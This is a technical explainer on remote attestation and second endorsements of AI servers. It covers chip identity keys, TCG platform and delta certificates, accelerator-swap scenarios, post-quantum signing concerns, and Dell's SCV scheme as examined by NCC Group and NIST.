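# Endorsements of AI servers by integrators, importers and inspectors

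## How a chip proves its identity and who can vouch for it

Remote attestation lets a computing device prove its identity, or the state of its software, to someone who cannot see it. The device signs a message with a secret key, and the distant party checks the signature. AI chip makers now build such keys into their chips and sign certificates for the keys, so that outsiders can recognise a genuine chip.

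After the chip leaves its maker, a server builder installs it, a laboratory may test it, a data-centre operator runs it, and a customs or inspection body may examine it at a border. Any of them could also sign a statement about the device. Such a statement is a second endorsement, meaning an endorsement of a device by anyone other than the maker of its chip. Its value depends on what the signer saw and how firmly the statement is tied to one physical object.

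### Keys, certificates and challenges

Devices of the same model are nearly identical when they leave the production line, and the maker gives each a serial number. Many products store that number in rewritable memory. The Trusted Computing Group is the industry body that specifies security chips for computers. Its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) notes that a user or an attacker can copy the number, and anyone with an exact copy can pass off a different machine as the original.

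A cryptographic key pair removes this weakness. The chip signs data with a private key that never leaves it, and the owner can give anyone the matching public key to check those signatures. To test a device, the checking party sends it a challenge, which is a new, large random number. The device signs the number and returns the signature, which the checking party verifies with the public key. Because each test uses a different number, a recorded answer from an earlier test will fail.

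The signature shows that some device holds the private key, but not which device. To identify it, the maker issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the public key to a description of the device. The checking party needs to hold only the maker's top-level public key, called the root, and can follow a chain of signatures from it to the individual chip.

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, is a real example of this process. NVIDIA publishes little about the internals, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by intercepting traffic between the chip and its software. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses during manufacture, and only one security engine inside the GPU can use it. A chain of five certificates leads from NVIDIA's root to the key that signs reports. The chip derives this signing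 key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of code or configuration.

The checking software replaces the root certificate that comes with the driver with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. After these checks, it fetches a signed report of 64 measurement records and compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state, even if its identity is genuine.

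### The roles in an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for such exchanges in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The device under examination is the attester. It produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself. An endorser, typically a manufacturer, produces endorsements, which are secure statements that vouch for the integrity of the attester's capabilities, such as its ability to sign evidence. The verifier uses the endorsements to help appraise the evidence, under a policy that the verifier's owner sets. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by sending confidential data to the machine or refusing to.

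On an H100, the signed report is evidence, and NVIDIA's certificate for the fused identity key is an endorsement. The chip itself signs the last certificate in the chain, so that certificate counts as coming from the device, not from an endorser. The architecture allows one organisation to be both verifier and relying party, as when a customer runs the checking software and then decides whether to use the GPU. "Verifier" can then refer to whoever does both.

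Under these definitions, the endorser need not be the chipmaker. Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), in *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements*, a draft update to the architecture, mention certification bodies as endorsers and say that endorsements carry, among other things, claims a device cannot make about itself. A related draft, the IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), lists distributors and device owners among the typical endorsers. Birkholz and colleagues give a reason for owners to act as endorsers. Someone with physical possession of a device can mount attacks that a remote stranger cannot, so an owner may want to trust only the machines on its own premises, and can run an endorser that signs only for those.

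### What the chipmaker's signature covers

A valid certificate and a correct answer to a challenge together show that a genuine chip of a given model holds a given key. NVIDIA says that these, combined with the measurements, prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

A chip's proof of identity is only as reliable as the factory step behind it. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, publishes the specification for Caliptra, a security block that chip designers can build into their products. According to the specification's threat analysis, an intruder between the chip and the signing equipment could submit their own key and get a certificate for it. A careless or corrupt process could also load the same secret into several chips. Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of the certificate request, but the specification still tells vendors to examine their production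 flow.

Even if the factory did everything right, a verifier may need to know more. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. A regulator checking whether a chip is where its export licence permits is in a similar position.

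A chip may pass through many companies between the factory and the data centre. A designer such as NVIDIA sells some chips directly to end customers and others to server builders such as Dell, Super Micro or Lenovo. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes sales channels in which a few large distributors sell mostly to resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world. An importer brings the finished server into a country, and an operator installs and runs it, sometimes for another company that owns it. Server builders are one kind of integrator, meaning a company that builds or modifies servers using other firms' chips.

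The chipmaker signs a chip's factory certificate before the chip goes into a server, so the certificate cannot record which server that is, who owns it or where it stands. The chipmaker may know some of this from its sales records, and it sometimes makes other equipment too. In its own network-switch trays, for example, NVIDIA also installs and certifies keys in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that holds keys and signs measurements. But the chipmaker knows less after each resale. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip. They note that under US export rules, neither NVIDIA nor a server builder is responsible for what a reseller does unless it knew of a planned diversion. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise finds that regulators lack a reliable way to track where chips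 end up. It suggests a central registry, alongside checks that use the delay in a chip's replies to estimate how far away it is.

### Four ways to tie a statement to a device

Someone further down the supply chain can provide the missing facts. But a statement such as "this server belongs to that hospital" must identify a specific server, and signing the statement does not by itself tie it to that machine.

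The simplest way to link an endorsement to a chip is by a label or serial number. The endorser writes the number into the statement, and an inspector later compares it with the sticker. A cheat only has to copy the sticker or move it to another device, and can leave the statement's signature intact. The real chip need not be present, and the device carrying the label need not work. US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with manufacturers' labels, and Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check that the equipment runs.

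A signed reference to a key already in the device is much harder to fake. The endorser reads the public key, sends a challenge to confirm that the device holds the matching private key, and signs a statement that contains the public key. This changes nothing in the device. The platform certificate, a server maker's signed parts list, works this way. According to the Trusted Computing Group, it refers to the endorsement key (EK), which is unique to each TPM. A counterfeit device can't pass with a copied statement because it lacks the private key needed to answer the challenge.

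The cheat must then do something harder, such as extracting the private key from the chip. NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe inside it, which Gu and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. Moving the chip takes less skill. If a statement places key K in a particular server and a technician moves the chip that holds K to a different server, the chip still answers challenges correctly. Moving takes more work if the statement covers the keys of several components, because they must all move together. A cheat could also leave the real chip somewhere else and forward challenges to it over a network, so that a box without the key seems to answer. Or the cheat could interfere earlier, when the endorser reads out the key, and get a key the cheat controls into the statement.

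The endorser can instead place a new key in the device. Existing standards provide for something similar. The Trusted Computing Group distinguishes an initial identity, which the manufacturer installs, from a local identity, which the owner can add later as a cryptographic counterpart to a company's asset tag. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, describes a data-centre operator issuing its own certificate, under its own root, for a device it has received. If that certificate covers the factory key, the operator has signed a reference to the existing key and has not added a new one, which would require a new secret. This is true even when the device stores the certificate.

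Caliptra lets a chip's owner add a new secret by having random values written into 32 bytes of one-time-programmable fuses reserved for the owner. After a reset, the chip derives a new identity key from these values and the factory secret together. To impersonate the chip, a thief who stole the factory secret before delivery must also extract the owner's values or interfere while the owner registers the new key.

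That moment of registration is the weak point. The owner needs evidence that the new key came from the chip, and the obvious evidence is the factory key, which by assumption the thief may hold. The CHIPS Alliance therefore says that the factory key must not be the only signal, and that the procedure has to resist a remote attacker who slips in a forged key. An endorser with physical access to the chip is well placed to meet these requirements, unlike one who works over a network. The fuses can also run out, so a second-hand buyer may find none left to program. Some hardware does not accept outsiders' credentials at all. For example, NVIDIA (2026) states that the separate security chips it uses as external roots of trust do not support attestation certificates from anyone else. A new key also doesn't tie a chip to its server, because the key moves with the chip.

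The fourth method is a physical record. The endorser closes the chassis with a numbered seal, or photographs scratches, solder joints and other features that would be hard to reproduce. To cheat, someone must open the case without leaving a trace, make a convincing replacement seal, or reproduce the photographed features on a substitute. There is no key to steal, and the record can reveal that someone took the server apart, which a key cannot. But a seal provides evidence only about the period after it was applied, and someone has to return to inspect it. Remote video can replace the visit, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that such inspections can be staged, including with synthetic video.

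Someone who wants to sign for a whole server probably needs both key-based methods, which identify a chip, and physical methods, which identify a box.

### Three things a second endorsement might add

A second endorsement might supply facts that the chipmaker lacks. It might add another party who would have to lie or be fooled for a false claim to pass. It might also be independent of the chipmaker's keys, so the verifier could still rely on it if those keys were stolen. People who recommend "a second signature" may mean any of these benefits, and one signature does not necessarily provide all three.

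Suppose an integrator builds a server around a GPU with public key K and delivers the server to a hospital in Lyon. The integrator signs a statement that the GPU with key K is in this server and that the hospital received the server. A verifier then requires the chipmaker's certificate for K, the integrator's statement about K, and a fresh signature made with the private key that matches K.

The verifier now has facts about the server and the hospital that the factory certificate doesn't contain, but they are only current as of the day of signing. If the hospital sells the server, a dishonest buyer can keep presenting the old statement and withhold any newer one. Thaler and colleagues note that an expiry date alone does not prevent this, because the old statement may not have expired; the verifier has to get current statements from a source it trusts, or check for revocations separately.

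Fraud would also require another party to lie. A corrupt employee at the chipmaker could certify a counterfeit, but the integrator would not have signed for its key. Someone corrupt at the integrator could invent a server, but would need a key that the chipmaker had certified. This protection works only if the verifier requires both signatures. If either is enough, a cheat can go to the more pliable signer, and adding the second endorser has made fraud easier. The protection also covers only what both parties vouch for. The integrator alone vouches for the claim about the hospital, so the chipmaker's signature doesn't support it. Thaler and colleagues therefore use the verifier's policy to set which endorser may vouch for which part of a device, and they reject using the device's own evidence to choose.

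Suppose a thief copied the private half of K before the GPU left the factory. The thief's computer, in any country, can then sign the challenge correctly. The chipmaker's certificate and the integrator's statement both refer to K, so the computer passes both checks. Both endorsers were honest and their statements were true when signed, but the integrator's statement adds no independent protection against the stolen key.

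The result is a little better if the thief steals the key the chipmaker uses to sign certificates, rather than a particular chip's key. The thief can then certify any number of counterfeits, but a verifier that also requires the integrator's signature will reject them because the integrator never signed their keys. The Open Compute Project draft gives this as one reason for operators to issue their own certificates, since devices already in the fleet stay trustworthy if the vendor's signing system is later compromised. It adds that the operator must still trust that system on the day it issues the certificate, although other signals about a device's authenticity may help. A counterfeit that arrives after the theft with a valid certificate could pass the integrator's check too.

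Protecting against a stolen chip key requires adding a new secret, as Caliptra's fuses allow. This removes the dependence on the chipmaker's keys, but the chipmaker must still be trusted because its circuits and firmware use the secret to derive a new key and keep that key hidden.

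## Platform certificates: the server maker's signed parts list

A TPM can prove that it is genuine even if it is in the wrong computer. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) does not cover how to tell that a legitimate TPM is the expected one in the expected device, and refers readers to the platform certificate for a solution.

A platform certificate is a signed statement that one particular computer contains one particular TPM. The computer's manufacturer usually signs it and can add a list of the computer's parts. *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024) describes programmes at Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel that already issue these certificates. HPE issues certificates for its ProLiant servers from the tenth generation on, and gives customers a free program that compares a server's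 current hardware with its certificate.

### What the certificate contains

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines version 1.1 of the format, with ten required fields and seven optional ones.

| Field | Status in version 1.1 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| EK certificates | Required | References to the certificates for the TPM's endorsement keys |
| Manufacturer, model, version (three fields) | Required | Text that the manufacturer chooses |
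| Issuer | Required | Name of the organisation that signs |
| Platform specification | Required | The Group's design specification that the computer follows |
| Certificate specification | Required | Version of the certificate format |
| Validity period | Required | Start and end dates |
| Type label | Required | Fixed text that marks the document as a platform certificate |
| Signature | Required | The issuer's signature over all the other fields |
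| Platform serial number | Optional | A serial number that the customer can see |
| Platform assertions | Optional | Security claims, such as the results of formal evaluations |
| Platform configuration | Optional | The component list and other properties |
| Manufacturer identifier | Optional | The manufacturer's number in a global register |
| Configuration address | Optional | Web address for the expected firmware measurements |
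| Policy reference | Optional | The issuer's rules for issuing certificates |
| Revocation locator | Optional | Where to check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate |

The EK field cryptographically ties the platform certificate to a physical object. It contains only a reference to the EK certificate, in which the TPM's maker has certified the TPM's public key. A verifier takes the public key from the EK certificate and has the TPM prove that it holds the matching private key.

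An EK can normally decrypt but not sign, so this test differs from the signed challenge an H100 answers. The verifier encrypts a random secret for the EK and specifies another key, which can sign. The TPM releases the secret only if that signing key is inside the same TPM. Once the verifier gets the secret back, it can send ordinary challenges and accept the signing key's answers as coming from the TPM in the certificate.

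An issuer should sign only if it is satisfied that the computer contains that TPM. Its signature also covers the Trusted Building Block, which is mainly the first code to run at start-up. The measurements that the TPM stores begin with this code, so a genuine TPM is of little use if someone has tampered with this code.

The serial number is usually optional, but the Group requires it when a company wants to set up its computers remotely. The company knows its computers' serial numbers from its purchase records. The certificates link each number to a TPM, so the company can send, say, a network access key that only the right computer can unlock.

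Each entry in the component list must give the part's class, manufacturer and model. The issuer may add a serial number, a revision, network addresses and whether a technician can replace the part in the field. A list can therefore meet the standard without identifying any individual part. The US National Security Agency (NSA) maintains paccor, a free tool that creates platform certificates, and the NSA's *Tutorial* for it includes a sample laptop. The sample gives a serial number for the laptop but not for its firmware or storage drive. If someone replaced the drive with another of the same model, the list would still match.

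A platform certificate can be either a key certificate or an attribute certificate. A key certificate, the kind websites use, puts a public key and facts about the key's holder in one document. An attribute certificate has no key pair of its own, as the NSA's *Glossary* explains, and attaches facts to an existing certificate, in this case the EK certificate. The Trusted Computing Group considers an attribute certificate warranted when the facts and the key have different life cycles. This is often true of servers, because an owner may replace the memory several times while the TPM keeps the same key. With an attribute certificate, nobody has to certify the key again when the memory changes.

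The platform certificate refers to the EK certificate rather than directly to the key, so the reference goes out of date if the TPM's maker reissues the EK certificate. The Group lists such a reissue among the reasons to revoke a platform certificate, along with replacement of the TPM and compromise of the issuer's signing system.

### Versions 1.0 to 2.1

The Trusted Computing Group published version 1.0 in January 2018 as the *TCG Platform Attribute Credential Profile*, adapting a credential from its older TPM 1.2 documents. This version could describe a computer as its maker built it, but could not record later changes.

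Version 1.1, from April 2020, added the delta platform certificate for such changes. It also let a component entry refer to the component's own certificate, and let one platform certificate refer to several EK certificates. The Group dropped the key certificate as redundant, but later reversed that decision. According to the NSA's *Which Spec Version?*, version 1.1 supports only attribute certificates, while 1.0 and the 2.x versions support both forms.

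Version 2.0 followed in July 2024. Its main addition was the trait, a small typed record that holds one fact about a computer or a part. In version 1.1, a component entry had a fixed set of fields, and issuers had no proper place to record anything else about a part. A 2.x entry is a sequence of traits, and the set of trait types can grow. Schiffman and Wiseman presented the plan six months before publication. They wanted the certificate to hold the data that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had asked for in its 2023 framework for hardware bills of materials, which are inventories of a product's parts.

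Besides make, model and serial number, the NSA's *All Classes and Interfaces*, the technical reference for paccor, defines traits for a public key, a reference to another certificate, a country of origin, and a geographic location down to the street address. Another trait records whether the hardware can detect physical tampering. Public keys matter most for AI chips, because a verifier can use them to challenge the chips.

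The current version, 2.1, dates from January 27, 2026. It lets any entity issue a platform certificate, although the Trusted Computing Group still expects the manufacturer to issue the initial one. Version 1.1 already let other companies in the manufacturing supply chain issue certificates. Companies no longer need to build their own signing systems to do so. The Group's *First commercial CA to support trusted platform certificates* (2024) announced a cloud-based signing system from Cyber Defense Institute, a Japanese security company in the NEC group.

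Under 2.1, the certificate can also rest on a root of trust other than a TPM. The Group's example is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, which gives a device a cryptographic identity with very little hardware. A certificate can cover more than one root of trust, which suits a server whose accelerators have their own identity keys.

Version 2.1 also has four registries of component classes, including one for storage and one for PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. An entry's registry shows how the issuer collected that part's data, so a verifier's software can collect it the same way and compare the results. In version 1.1, two of the three registries were only placeholders.

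The Trusted Computing Group published a companion specification in the same month. It requires suppliers of business PCs and servers to deliver platform certificates for the hardware and signed lists of expected measurements for the firmware. Customers can use these to check whether someone modified a machine in transit and whether a reseller's customisations are authentic. The Group leaves the checking software to others.

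### Delta certificates

When an integrator or reseller modifies a server, the factory's certificate no longer matches it. The integrator can't edit the certificate without breaking the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer didn't see the work. So the integrator signs a delta certificate, which contains only the changes and marks each affected part as added, modified or removed.

A delta refers to its base, the certificate it amends. If a reseller later modifies the server, the reseller's delta takes the integrator's delta as its base. A verifier starts at the newest delta, follows the references back to the factory certificate, and applies the changes in the order the companies made them.

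Version 1.1 lets any "authorized" entity that modifies a computer, typically a system integrator or reseller, issue a delta. The issuer must verify that the delta represents the changes adequately and refers to the right base. It must copy the manufacturer, model, version and any serial number from the base unchanged. It must not repeat or revise the manufacturer's security claims about the Trusted Building Block, and its changes to the hardware must not make those claims false.

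Under the strictest rule, the delta's issuer must not alter or replace the TPM or invalidate its endorsement keys (EKs). The Group's example of invalidating the keys is a command that replaces the secret seed from which the TPM derives them. After that command, the TPM could not prove that it was the one in the factory certificate, and the whole chain would no longer be linked to the machine. A new TPM therefore requires a new platform certificate.

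An integrator may, however, issue new endorsement keys with certificates, and refer to those certificates in its delta. The old keys stay valid, so the TPM can prove its identity with an old key or a new one. This is close to placing a new key in a device, and registration is again the weak point.

The specification contradicts itself on how long a delta lasts. One passage requires a delta to have the same end date as its base, while another only recommends that it not end earlier. An issuer can satisfy both by copying the base's end date.

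### Components with their own certificates

An AI server contains large assemblies that other companies build and test, such as a board with several accelerators. Version 1.1 lets the server maker's entry for such a board refer to a platform certificate signed by the board's maker. The server maker then doesn't have to copy the board's parts into its own list and vouch for things it never examined. Entries in the board's certificate can refer to further certificates, so the documents form a tree with the server's certificate at the top.

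The server maker can make this reference by giving either the issuer's name and the certificate's serial number or a hash of the certificate's signature. The hash is stricter, since it matches only one document. The verifier fetches each certificate, checks its signature, confirms that it matches the reference, and repeats this down the tree. According to the Group, the verifier can then confirm that the components have not changed since manufacture.

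That holds only if each part also passes a challenge, since anyone can keep a certificate after removing the part. Under version 1.1, every platform certificate must refer to a TPM's EK certificate, so strictly speaking only components with a TPM could have their own certificate. An accelerator such as the H100 keeps its identity key in its fuses, not in a TPM. Version 2.1 allows more kinds of root of trust, so it can cover such chips.

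### Eight accelerators and one swap

Suppose a manufacturer builds a server with two processors, memory and a TPM, and signs a platform certificate for it. An integrator buys the server, installs eight accelerators, A1 to A8, and signs a delta certificate with eight entries, each listing the status "added", a class, a manufacturer, a model and a serial number. The certificates still identify the server as the original manufacturer's model, although nearly all of its AI computing power now comes from parts the manufacturer never saw.

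A customer receives the server and acts as verifier. It checks both signatures and confirms that it accepts the manufacturer as a signer for the server and the integrator as a signer for the accelerators. It tests the TPM against the EK certificate. Then it merges the two lists, runs a program on the server to inventory the hardware, and finds that the inventory matches the merged list.

A year later, someone replaces A5 with B, another accelerator of the same model. Nobody issues a new delta. The result of the customer's next check depends on what B reports and what the integrator put in the existing delta.

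If B reports its own serial number, the inventory shows that A5 is missing and that an unlisted accelerator is present. Both certificates still have valid signatures and the TPM still passes its test, so only the comparison of serial numbers fails. That comparison can't distinguish a warranty repair from a theft. After an honest repair, the integrator can sign another delta that marks A5 as removed and B as added, and the next check will succeed, but the new delta would not record where A5 went. If the integrator had listed only the class, manufacturer and model of each component, without serial numbers, B would match the entry for A5 and the customer would not notice the replacement.

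If B reports A5's serial number, the inventory matches the list exactly. The thief could have rewritten the number in B's memory, if the product stores it there, or altered the program that collects the inventory. The customer can detect an altered program by also checking the measurements that the TPM signs, provided those measurements cover the program. This check doesn't help if the false number is in B itself, because an unaltered program will copy it into the inventory. B might not even need to be a working accelerator, since a cheap card that returns the right identifiers could pass if the program reads nothing else.

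The result changes if each entry in the delta also contains the accelerator's public key, as the 2.x traits allow. The customer then sends a fresh challenge to every accelerator and checks each answer with the key in the corresponding entry. B can copy A5's serial number but cannot sign with A5's private key, so it fails. If B is a genuine chip with its own certified key, the customer also learns that a real but unlisted accelerator is in A5's place. This works only if the customer sends the challenges. A program that only compares the key in the entry with the key the card reports could miss the swap, because B can copy A5's public key as well as its serial number.

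Even eight correct answers don't prove that the eight accelerators are in the same box as the TPM. Each chip answers with its own key, and the keys are linked only by the integrator's statement that the parts were together on the day it signed. A5 could be in another building, with someone forwarding the challenges to it. The customer could make forwarding harder by requiring the server's own measured software to query the accelerators over the internal connections, though a person with physical access could still tamper with those connections.

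### Limits of the statement

Anyone can create a signing key and produce a well-formed platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group leaves the choice of which issuers to trust to the verifier's appraisal policy. This choice is fairly easy for the factory certificate, since a buyer knows who made the server and can obtain that company's root key. It is harder for deltas, because the format has no dedicated field where a manufacturer could name the integrators it approves. In practice, the verifier's policy determines which integrators are authorized. A verifier that accepts deltas from any reseller lets a dishonest one rewrite the parts list. The reseller could steal an accelerator, mark it as removed, and leave a chain in which every signature is valid and the list matches the machine.

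Version 1.1 describes the platform configuration field, which contains the component list, as holding properties that are "not security related". A separate field holds the security claims, which concern the start-up code and evaluations of it. This division was reasonable for a business laptop in 2020, since a different memory module rarely endangers the owner. For an AI server, it wrongly classes the accelerators as unrelated to security. An integrator could remove all eight accelerators and every required claim in the factory certificate would remain true. The Group's 2026 companion specification instead treats a server's hardware composition as something customers need to verify. But a verifier who receives a version 1.1 certificate should not assume that its issuer took the same care over the parts list as over the TPM.

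Like any endorsement, a certificate describes the server only at the time of signing, and a dishonest holder can withhold a newer one. Delta chains make this easy because references run only from each delta back to its base, so the chain still verifies without its last document. A new delta also does not automatically cancel the old one. Version 1.1 provides for revoking a delta if someone compromises the issuer's signing system or if the issuer of its base revokes that base. An ordinary change leads to another delta instead, so a verifier that checks only for revocations would miss it.

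Some servers have their TPM on a small removable module. If a technician moves the module to another chassis, the certificate in effect moves with it. The component list could reveal the move, but only if it contains serial numbers or keys for parts that stayed behind.

### Signatures that must last as long as the server

The Group does not expect a platform certificate to expire during the normal life of the machine, so its signature must resist forgery for that whole period. Most signatures today rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate either kind of private key from its public key.

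An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists. Certificates aren't secret, so the danger to them begins only when that computer exists, but it then extends to every old certificate that verifiers still accept. Suppose a manufacturer signs certificates in 2026 that last until 2040, and an attacker calculates its signing key in 2036. The attacker can write a certificate for any machine and date it 2026. A verifier can't detect the forgery from the document, because the date is only as reliable as the signature over it. The attacker could also calculate the private half of a TPM's endorsement key and imitate that TPM in software on any computer.

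On August 24, 2026, the Group published guidance for judging whether a TPM is ready for post-quantum cryptography (PQC), meaning algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *TCG Defines Requirements for PQC-Ready Trusted Platform Modules* reproduces the announcement. A "PQC-ready" TPM implements version 1.07 of the Group's PC Client Platform TPM Profile. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM does not yet support that version but can receive an upgrade. The Group warns that platform identities, attestation keys and firmware measurements may need to remain secure for decades. It plans to certify TPMs against the new profile but has not yet defined the certification requirements.

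Milburn (2026) reported in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* that the general TPM specification now includes two post-quantum algorithms. ML-DSA produces signatures, and ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared secret. ML-KEM suits an endorsement key because that key is normally used to receive secrets, not to sign. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* defines which ML-KEM endorsement key certificates a TPM needs.

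An upgradable TPM may get its new endorsement key (EK) after the server has left the factory. The delta rules seem to cover this case, since an issuer may add EKs and refer to their certificates. It is less clear whether a firmware upgrade counts as a forbidden modification of the TPM, but the ban is meant to keep the existing keys valid, and an upgrade that preserves them would be consistent with that purpose. The natural way to show that the new key is in the right TPM is to have the TPM prove it with the old key, but that proof is worthless once attackers can calculate old keys.

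Even if a server has a PQC-ready TPM, an attacker with a quantum computer might be able to forge the server maker's signature on its platform certificate. The NSA's *Profile Matrix* lists a version of ML-DSA among paccor's typical signing methods for version 2.1, but only RSA for versions 1.0 and 1.1.

A delta with a stronger signature would not secure an old certificate. Under version 1.1, a delta may contain only changes, so a verifier still depends on the base for everything else. The delta also identifies its base by issuer and serial number, without a hash of the contents. An attacker who had the manufacturer's old signing key could forge a base with the same serial number, and the genuine delta would apply to it.

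The server needs a complete new certificate before the old signature becomes forgeable. The manufacturer could issue it from its factory records. Under 2.1, the server's owner could instead inspect the machine and issue the certificate, but the owner could vouch only for what is in the server that day, not for what left the factory.

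## Dell's factory certificates and the NIST trial of delivery checks

Under its Secured Component Verification (SCV) scheme, Dell offers a signed parts list with its PowerEdge servers and a program that compares a delivered server with the list. SiliconANGLE's *Dell Technologies announces new security solutions to protect customer data* (2020) reported that SCV would be available by the end of that year. Dell builds these servers around other firms' processors and accelerators, so an SCV certificate is a second endorsement by an integrator.

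Two outside examinations describe how SCV works. Dell commissioned the first from NCC Group, a security consultancy, which did the work in February 2021 and reported that April. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the second, a trial that also covered schemes from HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel, and published the results in December 2022.

### From the factory to the customer

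SCV depends on the integrated Dell Remote Access Controller (iDRAC), a small computer inside the server that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. The iDRAC has its own firmware and keys and works separately from the server's main processors.

NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021) describes the process, starting with the customer's order. Dell assembles the server, and a script running on it collects identifiers from the parts. iDRAC creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and signs a request for a certificate. Dell's certificate authority then signs a certificate that contains the parts list and iDRAC's public key. The authority holds its signing keys in hardware security modules, which can sign data without exposing the key. Dell stores the certificate in iDRAC and checks the server against it once before shipping. Dell also keeps a copy in a central location,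 according to its solution brief (2020).

The certificate contains a public key, so it is a key certificate rather than an attribute certificate that refers to a TPM. A verifier challenges iDRAC to check whether the certificate belongs to the server being checked.

The server arrives set to start up from the customer's network. The customer can then use its own copy of an operating system, not one that travelled with the machine. It downloads Dell's signed tools and runs the check. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, the main technical volume of the NIST report, describe what happens next:

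1. The program reads the certificate from iDRAC, checks its signature and follows the chain up to Dell's SCV root.
2. It challenges iDRAC to prove that it holds the private key that matches the certificate.
3. If either check fails, it reports a failure and does not go on to the parts.
4. Otherwise it takes a new inventory and compares it with the factory's list.
5. It reports any mismatches and writes a log of what the factory recorded and what the server contains now.

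None of these steps needs an internet connection. A pass means the server matches its own certificate. If someone replaced both the server and its certificate with those of another genuine Dell server, the check would still pass, so the customer also needs to compare the server's service tag (Dell's serial number for the machine) with the order.

### NCC Group's review

Dell asked NCC Group to consider one kind of attacker, someone who has temporary access to a server during transport. Such an attacker could intercept a shipment, plant something in the machines and send them on. NCC Group notes that the NSA has done this and sees no reason to think that only the NSA can. The attacks range in sophistication from a counterfeiter swapping in cheaper parts to a state adding hidden hardware that alters the signals between genuine parts.

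NCC Group's consultants reviewed the 14th and 15th generations of Dell servers. They had Dell's documents and source code, a workshop with its engineers, and network access to a running server in a lab. The review is more informative than an outside test because few independent researchers would get to read the source code. But Dell chose the questions, and the consultants reached the server over a network, although the attacker they had in mind would have physical access to it. NCC Group does not claim complete coverage.

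It concluded that Dell had a "mature product security program" and that the cryptography tied the certificate firmly to iDRAC. Each iDRAC protects its keys with a secret specific to that device, which makes it much harder to extract a key and clone it. The signing step relies on few other factory systems, so an intruder in those systems has less opportunity to interfere. iDRAC also checks the signature on its firmware at start-up, using a public key that Dell has written permanently into the chip. If an attacker reprograms the firmware memory in transit, iDRAC should therefore not start the altered code.

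The review did not consider a compromised factory or parts tampered with before they reached the factory. These exclusions matter because if a counterfeit network card is in the server when the script collects its identifiers, Dell signs a list that includes the counterfeit, and every later SCV check passes. The same is true if a dishonest employee of the server maker installed the card. NCC Group also did not examine the seals, escorts and GPS trackers that Dell may use for shipments.

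Two findings limit what passing the check can prove about the parts. Two of the servers' components, iDRAC and the TPM, could prove their identity to a remote party, but the inventory included an identity certificate only for iDRAC. For everything else, including processors, memory, drives and network cards, the inventory relied on identifiers that the parts reported.

NCC Group also found that the inventory itself does not use challenge and response. The program tests iDRAC first and then relies on it to report on the rest of the hardware. NCC Group considered this order important because a report from an unverified controller would give little assurance. But a genuine iDRAC can still pass on a false serial number from a part. In the earlier example of eight accelerators, this happens when the replacement reports A5's number and so matches the list.

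NCC Group attributed this weakness to the rest of the industry, because most component makers did not yet offer any way to challenge their components. It expected SCV to use such methods as they became available.

By the time of the NIST trial, Dell's SCV also compared the serial number of the TPM's EK certificate with the factory list, according to Diamond and colleagues. A match does not prove that the right TPM is present, but it shows a verifier which EK certificate to use when testing the TPM. In the NIST description, SCV itself still challenges only iDRAC.

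### NIST's trial, from manufacture to use

NIST ran the trial at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems with companies that volunteer products. Dell, HP, HPE, Intel and Seagate supplied computers or parts. The NSA supplied HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up), its open-source tool for checking platform certificates. Archer, Eclypsium and IBM provided software to keep inventories, scan firmware and collect alerts. The project began with laptops and added servers in a second phase.

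The NIST trial covered three scenarios. In the first, a manufacturer, reseller or other authoritative source creates a signed description of the machine and ties that description to a key in the hardware. In the second, an administrator receives a machine through a channel that nobody can vouch for, such as a shop, and tests it before use. In the third, the tests run again while an employee is using the machine.

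NIST also allows customers to create the signed description themselves. The lab did this in the first phase, using the NSA's paccor program to make certificates for the Dell and HP laptops. Such a certificate cannot reveal a part that someone swapped during delivery. In the second phase, Dell and HP provided laptops with certificates from the factory.

| Machine | Who signed the certificate | Where the customer got it | What checked it |
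|---|---|---|---|
| Dell server | Dell | iDRAC | Dell's SCV program |
| Dell and HP laptops | The laptop's maker | The laptop's start-up partition | HIRS |
| HPE server | HPE | The server's own secure storage | HPE's program |
| Laptops and a server in Intel's scheme | Intel | Intel's web portal | Intel's programs |

### How HIRS admits a machine

The main part of HIRS is a server that acts as a certificate authority inside the customer's organisation. Before any machine arrives, the administrator loads it with the root certificates of the TPM makers and computer makers that the organisation accepts. NIST recommends keeping new machines on a quarantined network until they pass its checks.

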